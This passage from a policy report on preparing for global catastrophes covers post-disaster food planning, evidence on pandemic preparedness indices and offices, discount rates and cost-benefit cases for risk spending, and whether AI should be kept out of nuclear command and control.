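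A targeted plan would cover how to produce food in the cold and dark. Governments could decide in advance how to divert animal feed to people, which hardier crops to plant and where to get the seed, and how to keep some trade going when every exporter is tempted to stop selling. They could also plan rationing with the companies that distribute food. The National Resilience Committee found that nine retailers account for about 94.5% of the food sold through British supermarkets. The committee regarded this concentration as a weakness, but it would also leave officials with fewer companies to coordinate.

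There is little public sign that any government has such a plan. The British risk register has no scenario for an eruption that ruins harvests, and the United States has not published the annexes that should cover feeding civilians. Outside researchers have gone further. In 2023, for example, a group including the charity ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, published proposals for Argentina. Argentina exports a lot of food, so its decisions would also affect many other countries.

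Britain has also shown limited interest in studying the problem internationally. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, including its effects on agriculture, and only Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

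## Do dedicated offices improve preparedness, and do they last?

Someone has to keep preparedness work, such as storing food or screening DNA orders, going for years between disasters. People who want a chief risk officer or an independent preparedness body assume that it would change what ministries do and that it would still exist when the country needed it. The evidence for the first assumption is thin, because researchers have mostly measured how prepared whole countries are, not what individual offices achieved. The evidence on whether offices last is better, and some of it is discouraging. In the United States, a pandemic office required by Congress lost all its staff within two years of opening.

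### Did better-prepared countries do better against Covid-19?

The best-known measure of preparedness is the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published the first edition in October 2019, just before the pandemic. The United States ranked first and Britain second. The American score was 83.5, and the average was 40.2. *Toward better pandemic preparedness* (Patel and Sridhar, 2021) points out that two years later the United States had the highest reported death toll in the world. Britain had seven times the 20,000 deaths that its chief scientific adviser had said would be a good outcome.

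Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, ran one of the first statistical tests of these scores, using COVID-19 deaths up to July 2020. Countries with higher scores had slightly more deaths per million people (a correlation of 0.31), but the score had no significant effect once the researchers adjusted for other differences, above all age. Each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher. High-scoring countries weren't clearly better at detecting the virus either, since the countries with the most air passengers from China generally found their first cases soonest, whatever their score.

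Part of the explanation is that well-prepared countries counted more of their dead. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) compared reported deaths with modelled totals for 2020 and 2021, and estimated that high-income countries had recorded about 75% of their Covid-19 deaths and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. A country could therefore seem to have done well because it tested few people and kept poor records. The relationship also changed over time. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that among the larger European Union countries and Britain, higher scores went with more deaths early in the pandemic but fewer by July 2021.

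Later studies tried to correct for these problems and still disagreed. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It adjusted infection and fatality rates for age, income, altitude and other background conditions, then tested 12 measures of preparedness, including the index. None had a meaningful association with either rate. Trust was much more strongly associated with lower infection rates. If the link were causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 40% of the world's infections.

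A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about the index in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They studied excess deaths, the number above what a country would expect in normal years, in 183 countries. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if every age group had died at the American rate. A ratio of 2 means that a country did twice as badly as the United States after allowing for age. Each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, even among countries with similar incomes. The United States remained an exception, because 40 of the other 56 high-income countries had lower ratios.

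The team found this association using estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. The association disappeared when the team substituted estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index.

Income is another difficulty, since rich countries usually score higher and also have other advantages in a pandemic. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries from 2020 to 2024 and found that higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in the first two years. But when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the association was no longer significant in most years. They concluded that the index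 mostly reflects a country's wider capacity. Their sample leans towards richer countries, and splitting it leaves fewer countries in each group, which makes a modest effect harder to detect.

Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, found more positive results, but not for Britain. Two of them also wrote the critique of national risk registers discussed earlier. The paper analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other countries and territories, and controlled for income and corruption. Among the non-islands, a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were ten points higher. Among the islands, which the paper defined to include Britain and Singapore, the score made no difference. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, against 193 elsewhere, probably because many of them could close their borders.

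The newer studies make it unlikely that preparation did any harm, although the earliest results had seemed to suggest that it did. They do not establish how much preparation helped.

### Why this reveals little about offices

A dedicated office is only a small part of what the index measures. The closest item is probably the indicator for emergency response operations, which broadly covers whether a country has a working emergency operations centre. In Ledesma and colleagues' 2023 study, its correlation with the death ratio was −0.03, compared with −0.60 for a general measure of government effectiveness. The near-zero correlation does not mean that operations centres are useless, because the index relies on public information, which can show that a centre or a plan exists but not whether a president or prime minister listens to the people in it.

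A study of the 2009 swine flu pandemic found much the same for written plans. *Analysis of 2009 pandemic influenza A/H1N1 outcomes in 19 European countries*, by Meeyai, Cooper and Coker, compared the completeness of national plans with changes in flu-like illness. Countries with more complete plans did not have fewer cases or later peaks. The few significant correlations linked better planning to worse outcomes, but there were no more than would be expected by chance. The researchers had no data on whether governments had followed their plans, and the disease was mild enough that many parts of those plans may not have mattered.

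All these studies compare different countries during one event, and none has a control group. Governments do not create preparedness offices at random. A competent government may be more likely both to set one up and to handle a pandemic well without it, while a government that has just mishandled an outbreak may set one up in response. *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?* criticises the research on similar grounds and adds that the usual measures miss the political leadership needed to use existing systems. Studies that follow the same countries over time would be more convincing. Boyd and colleagues cite one, which covered 191 countries and linked higher scores to smaller falls in childhood vaccination during the pandemic, but it concerned general capacity, not offices. Covid-19 is the only recent disaster large enough to test most countries at once, so there is no comparable evidence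 for nuclear war, a supereruption or a loss of control over AI.

Interviews can better show what an office might change. *Managing extreme risks* (2022), a report by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, draws on interviews with officials and outside experts about Britain's preparations. It found that departments had struggled to give risks priority over daily business, the centre of government had coordinated them weakly, and there was so little outside scrutiny that people generally judged preparedness only once a crisis had begun. The report recommended that departments keep managing risks, with their most senior officials explicitly responsible for contingency plans, and that a stronger Cabinet Office unit hold them to account. It also recommended that the government consider an external body modelled on the Climate Change Committee, which monitors British climate policy.

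These findings describe the gaps that a preparedness office is supposed to fill. But people explaining a failure afterwards can overestimate how much a different structure would have helped. Britain also already had a dedicated unit, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, throughout the period the interviewees criticised. The interviews are therefore better evidence that a weak unit fails than that a strong one succeeds.

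### The American pandemic offices

The United States has twice put a pandemic team in the White House and then lost it. The Obama administration set up the first in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It was a directorate for global health security and biodefence in the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for security policy. In May 2018 the Trump administration merged it into a directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Tim Morrison, who later ran the combined team, argued in 2020 that the merger was sensible streamlining and that the work had continued. Critics thought the White House had lost the one senior official who worked full time on pandemics. President Biden restored the directorate in 2021.

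Congress then tried to create a more lasting office. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022 required an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in the White House. It opened in July 2023 and took over the work of the Covid-19 and mpox teams, according to AHA's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the office as permanent. Its first director, Paul Friedrichs, came from the restored NSC directorate.

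| Date | NSC directorate | OPPR |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Created after the Ebola epidemic | |
| May 2018 | Merged into another directorate | |
| 2021 | Restored | |
| December 2022 | | Required by Act of Congress |
| July 2023 | | Opens |
| August 2023 | Its head leaves to run OPPR | First director starts work |
| 2024 | | 15 to more than 20 staff, depending on the account |
| January 2025 | A small team remains | Six staff remain after the change of president |
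| Mid-2025 | Its head resigns | Last staff leave |
| July 2026 | One bioresponse director | One director, on loan from the health department |

While it had staff, OPPR did a lot of coordination. A former leader of the office, writing for Think Global Health, credits it with directing the domestic responses to bird flu, Marburg virus and a new strain of mpox. The office also mapped all government spending on vaccines, drugs and tests, which helped move research money towards threats such as bird flu. Goodman's CNN report, *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, describes the office's regular meetings as the way agencies shared their plans. These accounts give the clearest picture of what such an office can change, but they come largely from people who worked there.

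In January 2025, TIME reported that more than half of OPPR's 18 staff were about to leave with the Biden administration. The rest had gone by the end of June. Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, resigned from the White House in July. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* names him as the head of OPPR, but Parker says he ran only the NSC directorate. After he left, no senior White House official was responsible for pandemics.

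A year later the administration began to reverse course. In early July 2026 it put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, in charge of OPPR and brought Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist, back to the NSC. By then the country had dealt with a record measles outbreak and cases of hantavirus from a cruise ship, and Ebola was spreading in Congo. The White House told NOTUS that three of its policy councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. Former officials praised both appointments but doubted that two people could do the work. The separate post of coordinator for global health security was still vacant, according to KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*.

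Nobody can tell which decision slowed which response during the year the office was empty because, as the campaign group American Oversight points out, the administration also cut staff at health agencies and cancelled vaccine research. A more specific example is the set of new rules Trump ordered in 2025 for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days. More than a year later, the White House had not released them. A former official told NOTUS that the people responsible kept leaving.

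The statute gave OPPR little protection. Congress can require a president to have an office, but it is much harder to make him staff it, and OPPR ended up as empty as the NSC directorate, which no statute required. The law did make the office easier to revive, since Brenner's appointment needed no new legislation, and it gave critics a legal duty to point to. The duty to plan for feeding civilians after a catastrophe has fared similarly, and Congress provided no effective way to enforce that duty either.

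Other American bodies have lasted much longer. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress created the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response in the health department. The organisation under it, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), was still working twenty years later, in September 2026. According to ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), some federal medical teams had no clear instructions in the first hours after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the law that created the post was meant to improve this kind of coordination. In 2006 the health department also set up a group of agencies to decide which vaccines, drugs and tests the country needs for emergencies. That group lasted 13 years before Congress wrote it into law in 2019, according to ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026). Both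 accounts come from ASPR itself, so they are better evidence that these bodies have survived than that they work well.

### Finland, Sweden and Singapore

Finland built its emergency supply system for a war or crisis that cuts off imports. The National Emergency Supply Agency, founded in 1993, stores grain, fuel and medical supplies, and brings companies and officials together to plan for shortages in each industry. A small charge on energy pays for this through a fund outside the ordinary state budget. In 2020 the agency released masks from its stores, which few European countries could do. It then bought more masks, but these proved unfit for hospitals, and its chief executive resigned.

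Finland's stocks would help after some extreme disasters, although officials did not design them for that purpose. They have traditionally held at least six months' grain. If the country lost 70% of its usual supply, as in the earlier example of a failed harvest, six months' grain would cover the shortfall for eight or nine months, but a volcanic or nuclear winter could last for years.

Sweden had similar stocks during the Cold War, along with shelters and detailed plans for civilians. When the threat receded, its governments sold most of the supplies and largely stopped planning for war. They resumed planning in 2015, after Russia seized Crimea. The agency now responsible was formed from three others in 2009 to deal with accidents and crises of all kinds. In January 2026 it became the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency, reflecting its renewed focus on war. Its general preparations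 would be useful in many disasters, but global catastrophes are not its main concern. Sweden's experience is a warning that a country can dismantle a well-established system within about a decade if the system seems to have lost its purpose.

Singapore has relied less on a separate agency. The committee of senior civil servants that the OECD described in 2009 was meant to identify risks that fell between ministries, and it linked them to the annual budget. In an emergency, a committee of ministers led by the home affairs minister takes charge. After Covid-19 the government decided it needed a specialist body for one risk, and in April 2025 it opened a Communicable Diseases Agency, which combined work previously divided between several health organisations. The general system could cover extreme risks, but Singapore does not appear to publish a list of the risks it covers. The country's low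 death toll from Covid-19 is weak evidence that the system works, because other islands with very different governments also did well.

### What helps an office last

There are too few cases to prove which features matter, but they are evidence against relying on a statute alone. OPPR lost its staff despite having a statute, while the American group that chooses emergency medicines lasted for years without one. A law probably works best when it also makes neglect visible, for example by requiring a report on a fixed date or reserving money that the government can't spend on anything else.

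Finland's energy charge continues unless parliament decides to abolish it, whereas an office that depends on each year's budget can shrink because nobody argued for it. An office with money to spend also gains outside supporters. Drug companies invest in emergency vaccines partly because American officials tell them what the government will want in future, so they would notice quickly if those officials disappeared. The White House pandemic office, OPPR, had less of this support because few businesses depended on its meetings.

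Access to the head of government makes an office more useful but can also make it less likely to last. A former official told NOTUS that agencies sometimes need someone in the White House to "break the tie". But the people closest to a president tend to leave with him, and the next president may distrust what they built. An organisation inside a department has less authority but a better chance of keeping its experts. This trade-off is milder in Britain, because a chief risk officer in the Cabinet Office would normally be a civil servant who stayed on after an election. Even so, ministers have reorganised the Cabinet Office's emergency units twice since 2022, most recently by merging them into the COBR Directorate.

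The longest-lived bodies also have work to do in ordinary years. Singapore's officials had a budget to prepare, and Finland's agency has stocks to maintain. Such work keeps staff in practice and gives ministers a reason to keep funding them, but routine emergencies can take over. The American medicines group has partly solved this problem. ASPR describes the group's mission as preparing for highly unlikely events, and its members do this by regularly assessing which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are most serious, then checking whether suitable drugs, vaccines and tests are in development. These products take years to develop, so the group has decisions to make even when there is no emergency.

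## How much is preparation worth?

A finance ministry deciding whether to fund a preparedness office has to weigh a definite cost against a disaster that may never happen. Economists start with the expected loss, which is the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability. If a disaster would cost £100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening this year, the expected loss is £1 billion. A measure that halves either the probability or the damage is worth £500 million a year.

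Governments also apply an annual discount rate to later benefits. The value of a measure is the expected loss it removes in each future year, discounted to today and added up, minus what the measure costs:

V = Σ (pL − p′L′) / (1 + r)^t − C

Here p and L are the probability and cost of the disaster in year t without the measure, and p′ and L′ are the same quantities with it. The discount rate is r, and C is the cost of the measure in today's money. The measure passes the test if V is greater than zero.

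### A break-even sum for *Future Proof*

Ord and colleagues recommended a risk-management scheme that would cost £8.26 million a year, and compared spending of this kind with the cost of Covid-19. In March 2020 Britain's official forecaster expected the government to borrow £55 billion in 2020–21. By November it expected £394 billion. The difference, £339 billion, is a rough measure of what the pandemic cost the government in its first year.

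The scheme costs £8.26 million a year and a Covid-sized event costs £339 billion, so the scheme breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of such an event by 0.0024 percentage points, or about 1 in 41,000. If such events happen about once a century, that means reducing the chance from 1% a year to 0.9976%. A British office could do little to prevent an outbreak that began abroad, but it might reduce the damage. To break even that way, it would have to save £826 million per event, about a quarter of 1% of the cost.

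The £339 billion measures the harm imperfectly, because it includes wage subsidies, which cost the government money but went to households, and leaves out the deaths and the costs of later years. Correcting it would not change the result much. Even if the true loss were a tenth as large, the scheme would need to cut the yearly chance by only 1 in 4,100.

Nobody has measured how much such an office reduces the risk. The studies of Covid-19 compared whole countries, and their findings conflicted on whether preparation helped. Cutting the yearly chance of a pandemic by 1 in 41,000 means one fewer pandemic every 41,000 years, which no government could ever observe. The office would have to achieve very little to justify its cost, but it would achieve nothing if nobody read its reports. It could even do harm. If departments relaxed because somebody else was watching, as Chisholm feared, and the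 yearly chance rose by 1 in 41,000, the expected damage would equal the cost of the scheme.

Most of the £8.26 million also pays for people who would press for other spending. Suppose the measures they recommended cost £1 billion a year. To justify its cost, the whole programme would then have to cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by about 0.3 percentage points, nearly a third of a once-in-a-century risk. This test is much harder to pass than one that counts only the £8.26 million, and it is probably fairer. Almost any cheap scheme can pass the easier test, so it doesn't help a minister choose between them.

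### The discount rate

The Treasury sets its discount rate in the Green Book, its guidance on judging the costs and benefits of public spending. Until October 2026 the rate was 3.5% a year after inflation for the first 30 years, falling in steps after that. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) explains how officials built it up:

- 0.5% for pure time preference, society's impatience to have benefits sooner;
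- 1% for catastrophic risk, an allowance for disruptions that an appraisal would not normally include;
- 2% for the wealth effect, because people in future will probably be richer and an extra pound will matter less to them.

At a discount rate of 3.5%, a Covid-sized loss of £339 billion ten years from now has a present value of about £240 billion. If the government paid £8.26 million today to reduce the risk of that loss, it would need to cut the probability in that year by 1 in 29,000 to break even. The discount rate matters much more over longer periods.

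Ord and colleagues wanted the Treasury to set pure time preference at zero, so that a benefit would not count for less merely because it came later, and to make the discount rate fall faster in the long run. They also argued that the discounting formula does not work for major disasters, which could leave people poorer. Its wealth effect assumes continued growth, but a stock of food is most valuable after growth has stopped.

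The Treasury had already accepted part of the ethical argument. For projects lasting more than 50 years, officials had to repeat the calculation without pure time preference and explain the difference. They also discounted effects on health and life at 1.5%, so the full 3.5% rate applied mainly to a pandemic's economic damage.

In June 2026 an independent review for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), proposed a broader change. It kept pure time preference at 0.5% but lowered the growth forecast and added an adjustment for rare economic disasters, arriving at a standard rate of 3%. It also proposed a rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, whose benefits are greatest when society is doing badly, and gave pandemic preparedness as an example. A department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualified for the lower rate.

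The table shows what £1 million of future benefits is worth today under each set of rates, including the lower rates for later years.

| Rates | In 10 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Book before the change (3.5% at first) | £709,000 | £197,000 | £51,000 |
| The same without pure time preference (3%) | £744,000 | £248,000 | £77,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects (3%) | £744,000 | £251,000 | £78,000 |
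| Freeman and Groom, social insurance (1.5%) | £862,000 | £524,000 | £339,000 |

Freeman and Groom's standard rates are almost the same as those Ord and colleagues would have got by removing pure time preference, although the review rejected that step. The social insurance rate makes a far larger difference, because under it a benefit a century away would be worth more than six times as much as under the old rates.

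The government cut the main rate to 3% in the October 2026 Budget. The University of York, where Freeman works, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part (University of York, 2026). It is less clear whether they adopted the 1.5% rate, which matters most for preparedness. The Treasury had presented the cut in September as part of a plan to boost investment, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026).

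### A case based on people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the American government should spend far more on extreme risks even if it counts only its present citizens. Other arguments for such spending often appeal to future generations. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Their argument has five steps.

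1. **The risk is substantial.** Ord's figures of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, combined with his 5% for full-scale nuclear war, give a chance of about 17% over the next century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.
2. **Americans share it.** With fewer than nine billion people in the world, each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. An American's risk over the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
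3. **Governments can reduce it at a known price.** Shulman and Thornley list measures such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
4. **The measures would work at least a little.** They assume a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the decade's risk, from 1.85% to 1.75%. This would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
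5. **Those lives are worth more than the cost.** American agencies estimate what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they value one life at $7 million, the lowest figure the transport department uses. At that price the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%.

About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans already alive. Counting only those life-years leaves a benefit of $517 billion, still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures throughout, and they think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. The benefits are more than 20 times the costs if the cut is that large, each life is valued at $11.8 million (the transport department's main figure), and the discount rate is 3%.

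### Doubts about the probabilities

The first step depends on Ord's estimates. If all three were ten times too high, and the measures removed the same share of the risk, the benefit under the cautious assumptions would fall to about $60 billion, far below the programme's cost. Under the more favourable assumptions, the benefits would still be nearly twice the costs.

Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates do not have to be exact, and that near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis make it reckless to put the risk of nuclear war this century below 1%. Their answer is better for pandemics because it does not require forecasts of unprecedented events. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century, and one estimate put the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year,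 slightly more than their pandemic measures would cost.

This answer applies to most of the spending, because about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise is for biological threats. At most $20 billion is for nuclear weapons and AI. On their cautious assumptions, the nuclear and AI measures would break even if they cut the risk by about 0.003 percentage points over the decade. Even if Ord's estimates for those two dangers were ten times too high, the measures would have to remove only about 2% of the risk to break even.

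The fourth step is weaker. To support the cut of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail, and that experts disagree about the effects of their nuclear proposals. Their pandemic argument also needs the yearly risk to fall by a fifth, which they think is easily achievable but do not demonstrate. The sum for *Future Proof* does not demonstrate its cut in risk either, but Shulman and Thornley's proposals would cost much more.

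### Benefits to other countries

Most of the benefits go abroad, but Shulman and Thornley leave those out of their main calculation. The benefits to Americans alone justify the spending because the United States has 330 million people. Britain has about 69 million, so with the same cautious figures its own benefit would be about $136 billion, and it could not justify paying $400 billion alone.

Britain could still justify paying a share of the cost or funding the cheapest measures on the list. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost, which could make even a $1 trillion programme worthwhile for the group. But each country would be tempted to let the others pay. Shulman and Thornley also see a moral case for counting foreign lives, and note that the Biden administration counted harm to other countries when it estimated the damage from carbon emissions. A government that did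 the same for pandemics would find many more measures worth funding, though it would have to defend that choice to its taxpayers.

### How much future generations should count

The dispute over future generations is only partly about discount rates, which determine how much weight to give people who will live later. Extinction would mean that those people never exist, and many people do not regard this as a loss in the same way as harm to people who will exist. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that it would be an overwhelming loss.

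Shulman and Thornley think that democratic governments can't base policy on that argument because, if losing the future is bad enough, it would justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in the risk. A government might raise taxes and cut pensions to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. But a person can think extinction is uniquely bad, perhaps because it would end everything earlier generations had built, and still set limits on what the present generation should give up.

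Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of what longtermists want, because it would lead governments to take the best measures first, and those make later ones less useful. In their illustration, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. If wastewater monitoring halves the chance that a spreading pathogen causes a catastrophe, the total risk falls by 0.5 percentage points. If safer laboratory research then halves the chance of spread, the total risk falls by only another 0.25 points.

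Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation are an exception, because they would save too few people alive today to pass the ordinary test. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens were willing to pay for the sake of the future. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. Public support may depend on how the question is put. In a survey they cite, the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

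### Spending targets and protected budgets

Governments may not budget for preparation next year even when the calculation favours it. The House of Lords committee noted that officials responsible for national security and critical infrastructure already spend on prevention, and wanted civilian departments to do the same. It recommended a "flexible and evidence-based" target for spending on resilience, set according to which capabilities the proposed Office for Preparedness and Resilience found the country needed. A register of ageing infrastructure would help to show where money was most urgently needed.

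In its March 2022 reply, the Cabinet Office agreed with the principle of investing in resilience and promised to explore it in a forthcoming strategy, but did not commit to a target. The government never created the office that was supposed to calculate one. Without that calculation, a target would be fairly arbitrary, and departments could meet it by relabelling existing spending.

Ord and colleagues proposed an international version, in which countries would promise to spend a fixed percentage of GDP on extreme risks. This would make governments less likely to wait for one another to pay. They hoped it would also keep the funding in place after public attention had faded. They modelled the proposal on NATO's target of 2% of GDP for defence and the 0.7% of national income that rich countries had promised for overseas aid.

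The two models have since fared very differently. In February 2025 the British government cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for more defence, according to New Economy Brief's *The Digest* (2026). Four months later NATO's members raised their target to 5% by 2035, including up to 1.5% for wider security, which could cover some civilian preparedness. Defence had the advantage of a visible threat and powerful allies. A target for extreme risks would usually have neither, so it would probably need stronger protection, such as Finland's separate charge on energy or the endowment that Ord and colleagues wanted for their institute.

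## Should AI be kept out of nuclear command and control?

In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues proposed that the British government keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system for detecting an attack and ordering a nuclear strike. Hardly anyone in this debate wants to let a computer start a nuclear war. Most of the disagreement is about using AI for tasks before and after the decision to strike, such as interpreting radar signals, comparing options and sending out orders.

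### What AI could do at each step

NC3 works as a chain of six tasks, and AI could help with or take over any of them.

| Task | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track the missile | Pick out faint or unusual launches |
| Assessing | Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack, and by whom | Combine sensor readings and reject false ones |
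| Advising | Commanders present the possible responses | Draft and compare options, or predict the enemy's reaction |
| Deciding | A president or prime minister orders a strike or does not | Select a response that leaders approved in advance |
| Transmitting | Coded orders go out over several networks | Detect cyber attacks and reroute messages |
| Executing | Crews check that the order is genuine and launch | Guide weapons, or launch them without a crew |

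The first four tasks may have to fit into a few minutes. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) write in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15, and they quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. The system also has to keep working, with much poorer communications, after explosions or cyber attacks have destroyed parts of it.

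The United States and the Soviet Union began to automate threat detection, message handling and weapon guidance in the 1960s. According to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, American early-warning systems still use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, describe nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon as "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continues on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that the safety frameworks for managing this change do not yet exist. The two accounts are compatible, since the Pentagon could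 adopt AI slowly and still lack these frameworks.

### Three positions

Ord and colleagues wanted no AI in any of the six tasks. They asked the Ministry of Defence to work out how Britain could credibly commit to this, make the commitment, and then press for an international agreement. Their one-sentence justification was that the history of nuclear near misses shows that AI, or automation generally, would raise the risk of an accidental launch "without proportional benefits".

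They also wanted Britain to renounce cyber operations, including spying, against the NC3 of countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This makes sense because a government that finds foreign software in its warning system can't easily tell whether it is meant to watch the system or disable it. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so the promise would not clearly protect four of the nine nuclear-armed states.

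The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created, asked for much less than Ord and colleagues did, although they cited it as having made a similar recommendation. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, the commission called on the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. A footnote adds that AI *should* help with early warning, launch detection and combining sensor readings, partly because it might eliminate false detections. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since said in some form that humans will stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

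The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify such statements. They still expected the statements to help, because a country that trusts its rivals not to build an automatic launch system has less reason to build one itself. They also noted that some leaders may trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order, a motive that a political agreement probably would not remove.

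Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated nuclear response, because an enemy who expected to strike before the president could respond might be tempted to try. The president would decide in advance how to answer different kinds of attack, and AI would detect an attack, choose the matching response and order it. This goes further than Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" of the 1980s, which leaders would activate only if they feared losing command of their forces. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) mentions experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that give the argument some support. They suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

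The article is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin also considered forces that could survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on intelligence warning, and placing weapons close enough to rivals to give them equally little time to respond. They saw serious drawbacks in every option and wrote that their main concern was not which one America chose. They admitted that AI might ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree". O’Brien (2019) replied a few weeks later, in *Whither Skynet?*, that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

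Relying on weapons that can survive a first strike seems much safer, and Britain already does this. One of its missile submarines is always on patrol, carrying a handwritten letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister therefore does not have to order retaliation before the first missile lands. The United States and Russia also have missile submarines, but they could lose their silo-based missiles by waiting. Keeping AI out of early warning would probably be less of a disadvantage for Britain than for either of them.

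### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Controllers alerted missile crews, and fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. The attack on the screens was a training scenario that somebody had run on a computer connected to the live warning system.

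On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, an officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow, saw his satellite system report one American missile launch and then four more. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He reported a false alarm without being sure he was right. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) thinks people imagine someone like Petrov when they call for a "human in the loop".

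These cases are good evidence that automated warnings go wrong in ways their designers did not expect, and that people can catch the error by comparing the warning with other evidence. They are weaker evidence against AI in particular, because neither system used AI in the modern sense. A program that compared the NORAD display with satellite and radar readings might have rejected the 1979 alarm faster than the officers did.

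### How often an alarm would be real

Even an excellent warning system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. The following figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000, the system detects 99% of attacks, and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 100,000 a day. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

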